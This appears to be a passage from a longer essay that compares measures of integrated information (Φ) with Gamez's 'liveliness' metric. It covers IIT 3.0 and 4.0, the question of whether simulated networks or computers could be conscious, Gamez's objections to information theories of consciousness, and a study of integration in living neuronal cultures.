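In *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018), Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared six measures on networks of eight nodes. Each node's next value was a weighted sum of the nodes' current values plus random noise, so the nodes were not binary. No two measures agreed consistently across all the analyses, even though five of the six descend from Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 measure.

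Part of the explanation is that the newer measures no longer give equal probability to every possible past state. They use the states that the network visits on its own, which makes them applicable to recordings. This small change has large effects. There are two natural ways to write the average information lost across a partition:

- the information that the whole network's present state carries about its past, minus the sum of what each part's present state carries about that part's past
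- the uncertainty about the past that remains when the parts are considered separately and added up, minus the uncertainty that remains for the whole

With equal probabilities, both give the same number. With the states the network visits, they generally don't, and each has become a separate measure.

Suppose two unconnected neurons never change state and always start either both on or both off, with equal probability. The pair's present state gives 1 bit of information about its past, and so does each neuron's state alone, so the first formula gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit. The second gives zero, because no uncertainty about the past remains whether the neurons are considered together or separately. Mediano and colleagues suggest interpreting a negative value as redundancy, which makes sense here, but then the formula doesn't measure integration alone.

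Their noisy, continuous networks are too different from weightless neurons to provide much direct evidence about liveliness. But the results are a reason not to assume that a measure will track Φ just because it starts from the same intuition.

### Which Φ to match

Gamez and Aleksander tested liveliness against the 2008 measure, and two newer versions of IIT have been published since. Φ 3.0 depends on how the present state constrains both the previous state and the next one. The calculation also covers what every subset of neurons contributes, and it cuts connections in one direction at a time.

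The one-way cuts change the result for SpikeStream's two linked pairs, A with B and C with D. The whole network's Φ falls from 1 bit to zero because one of the permitted cuts would remove the connections from C and D back to A and B, and the network has none. The single cluster that liveliness finds there is therefore an even worse match for the Φ result.

In the table above, the 2008 measure in a given state has a rank correlation of only 0.622 with its revision, Φ 3.0. Liveliness could therefore match the 2008 measure perfectly and still be a mediocre guide to Φ 3.0.

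Φ 3.0 doesn't always have a unique value, either. For each group of neurons, the calculation selects the set of neurons whose past or future that group constrains most irreducibly, and sometimes there is a tie. Take a neuron that computes B AND C and is now off. Knowing this raises the probability that B was off from 1/2 to 2/3, a shift of 1/6. The same is true of C. For B and C together, the cut that makes the least difference also shifts 1/6 of the probability, so B, C and the pair tie. Later steps depend on which one is chosen, so two programs that break ties differently can report different values of Φ for the same network in the same state.

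*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) uses two quantities where the 2008 theory had one. The first, φₛ, measures how irreducible a system is and determines where the complexes are. The second, Φ, is supposed to correspond to the amount of consciousness and is a sum over all the causes and effects that subsets of the complex specify and all the ways these overlap.

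φₛ and Φ can differ greatly. In one example, six neurons in a ring have a φₛ of 1.74 and a Φ of 7.65. Six neurons that each have different connections have a Φ of 11,452, because their causes and effects overlap in more than 1.5 million ways. Liveliness adds up influences on individual neurons, so it is unlikely to track a sum like Φ. It is more likely to track φₛ, which also stays the same however many neurons a copying ring has.

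### The computer and the network it simulates

A bigger problem for machines is that the networks in SpikeStream are simulations. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness: Here, There but Not Everywhere*, argue that the Φ of a simulated brain is as virtual as the gravity of a simulated star, and that finding out whether a computer is conscious requires analysing its physical components, such as transistors. They suspect that a computer would break up into many tiny complexes, because each component of a digital circuit has few inputs and outputs.

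Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, support this with a small stored-program computer that simulates other systems exactly. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) describes a case in which four logic gates form a single complex with many causes and effects. A computer of 117 gates reproduces everything the four gates do, but as a whole it has a φ of zero. Some of its parts, such as the clock and the memory registers, have small φ values, and the structures they specify would be the same whatever system the computer was simulating.

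IIT does not limit consciousness to biology. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as a human one if its physical causal structure was similar enough. So on IIT's view, a high Φ for one of Gamez's networks would predict consciousness in a machine whose physical parts were wired like the network. It would imply nothing about the desktop computer running the simulation.

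One could instead apply liveliness to the computer's gates, which would take only a few lookups per gate. But liveliness is least reliable for judging whether the computer is one integrated system or a collection of fragments, which is the question that matters under IIT. It merges clusters so readily that it could easily yield one large cluster for a computer that is fragmented according to IIT.

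Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, question the choice of hardware elements as the units of analysis. According to IIT, consciousness can't depend on an outside observer's point of view, but they reply that "a computer made of gates" is itself an outside description. The units that best capture the system's own organisation might be combinations of many hardware variables. Kanai and Ma also point to IIT's exclusion postulate, which allows a system to be conscious at only one level of detail, the one where it is most irreducible. If a system can be conscious at several levels, a simulation might be conscious at the level of its simulated neurons even though it is not conscious at the level of the gates.

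Kanai and Ma require a simulation's internal mechanisms to respond to every relevant intervention as the original's would. A film of a brain fails this test, as does Balduzzi and Tononi's playback network, so they don't claim that every simulation is conscious. They also don't claim that exclusion is false, but they seem right that the disagreement is about exclusion. The 117-gate example shows what follows from IIT with exclusion included, and somebody who rejects exclusion has no reason to accept the conclusion about the computer.

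*Life as Plasmas* (2026) agrees with IIT about digital simulations, but for a different reason. It argues that causal power requires a physical substrate that sustains itself against dissipation, and that the "what if" cases that define Φ must correspond to perturbations that physically occur. Noise produces these perturbations in some materials, but a digital simulation can leave the "what if" cases untested. This objection would also apply to liveliness, because the program looks up what a neuron would do if an input flipped but never flips the input in the running network.

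### Gamez's doubts about information

Gamez later raised a more basic objection to theories like Tononi's. In *Information Theories of Consciousness*, Gamez imagines measuring the voltages of 24 memory cells in a computer. If voltages above 0.75 volts count as 1 and the rest as 0, the standard code for text turns them into the word "red". With a threshold of 0.55 volts and a different code, the same voltages give the word "blue". The word depends on what Gamez calls an interface, a way of measuring the system and interpreting the measurements. An observer has to choose the interface, so there is no fact about which word is really in the memory.

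If consciousness is correlated with a certain pattern of information, that pattern should be absent from an unconscious brain. But Gamez thinks that someone with enough freedom to design interfaces could probably extract any pattern from any brain, conscious or not. Using a different interface also does not change what the computer or brain does, so it is hard to see how the information could cause anyone to report being conscious.

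One reply is that Φ doesn't allow so much freedom, because its units have to follow definite rules when someone perturbs them. An arbitrary code for reading "blue" out of a memory chip usually won't pass that test. This is a good answer to the example of the two words but a weaker one to the general worry, because somebody still has to decide what the units are, and Balduzzi and Tononi's eight-input neuron shows how much Φ can depend on that decision.

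Gamez recommends setting information theories aside until somebody solves these problems, or reinterpreting them as theories about physical patterns. Under the second option, the experiments that support IIT are evidence that consciousness accompanies certain patterns of neural firing, which the algorithm happens to be good at finding. This resembles IIT's own focus on physical causes but is more cautious about machines. IIT implies that silicon with the right causal structure is conscious, whereas Gamez thinks the evidence leaves open whether the pattern matters by itself or only when it occurs in neurons.

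In the 2014 paper on data patterns, Gamez describes evidence that would help to settle this. Researchers would have to find the same pattern in different materials of a conscious brain at different times, such as in the neurons at one time and in the glia (the brain's other main type of cell) at another. Replacing neurons with chips wouldn't help, because the person would report being conscious either way, and the experimenter would have to decide in advance whether to believe the reports. Nobody has reason to expect patterns to move between materials in the way this test requires.

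A fast measure could still be useful for the research Gamez favours. Calculating Φ for a brain at many levels of detail would take far too much computation, but a fast approximation could help find neural patterns worth testing.

### Integration and a world to represent

In *Aristotle's Laptop* (2012), Aleksander and Helen Morton argue that a conscious mind needs both integrated information and states that represent the world, so integration alone cannot show that a system is conscious. The network acquires these states by iconic learning, which copies patterns from the world into its neurons, as with the four faces. The states must also compensate for the body's movements, so that a red object seems to stay in place when the eyes move. Information about movement ties together the colours, edges and shapes that different areas of the brain process separately.

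In a review of the book, Gamez saw this as an advantage over IIT, which risks implying that nearly everything is conscious. Even a stone has internal states with some integration, but these states probably don't represent a world from the stone's point of view. Aleksander and Morton would therefore not consider a high liveliness score enough to show consciousness, although a low one would count against it.

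Training may strengthen one of the two requirements while weakening the other. An untrained weightless network moves between states at random, so every state is equally likely and carries the maximum information, but the states have no causal relationship to one another. Training creates causal relationships but also makes the learned states more likely, which reduces the information each one carries. Gamez notes that the best balance is unclear. The stored patterns in the Hopfield network have low Φ, which suggests that the best balance may not occur in states that represent something.

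Gamez also raises an objection to the idea that consciousness requires learning. If a machine has learned about its surroundings and someone makes an exact copy, both can then run without input in a completely different place. They go through the same states, so presumably they are equally conscious, even though the copy never learned anything from the world. This is a good argument against requiring a particular history. A theory could still require a particular kind of state, but someone would have to specify that kind precisely enough to measure it, and labelling a layer of neurons "motor data" doesn't make its states about movement.

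### Integration in a dish

Cultures of living neurons avoid the problem of simulation because their connections are physical. In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) ran 27 experiments on 12 such cultures, recording from up to 992 electrodes at a time. Two hidden sources in a computer determined the probabilities of electrical pulses at 32 other electrodes. Across 100 sessions, the neurons came to respond differently depending on which source was active.

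Nobody could calculate Φ for a network of this size, so Mayama and colleagues used Φ_R, which estimates the information that two electrodes' activity carries together but not separately. They calculated it for pairs of electrodes that responded selectively to a source, used the results as link strengths in a graph, and found the cut that removed the least total link strength. They repeated this within each piece to find a main complex.

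Integration rose in the early sessions, then settled at a lower level that was still above where it started. It had a mean rank correlation of 0.879 with an estimate of how much the stimuli changed the network's "beliefs" about the sources. Mayama and colleagues infer that integration increases when a network is learning most from its inputs. The correlation is strong, but integration was measured with a proxy that considers only two electrodes at a time. If one neuron computes the XOR of two others that fire at random, its output shares no information with either input alone, so a pairwise measure can miss the dependence.

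The procedure used by Mayama and colleagues suggests an improvement to liveliness. Both methods begin with the strengths of individual connections, but Mayama and colleagues then look for the weakest place to divide the network. Standard algorithms can find this minimum cut without trying every split. Doing the same with live connections would fix some of the errors described in the last section. In the SpikeStream network of two linked pairs, the minimum cut severs one live connection, while separating A from B severs two. The resulting scores of 1 and 2 would match the 2008 values of Φ in bits, as would the score for a ring of copying neurons. But two AND neurons that are both on would still score 2 instead of zero.
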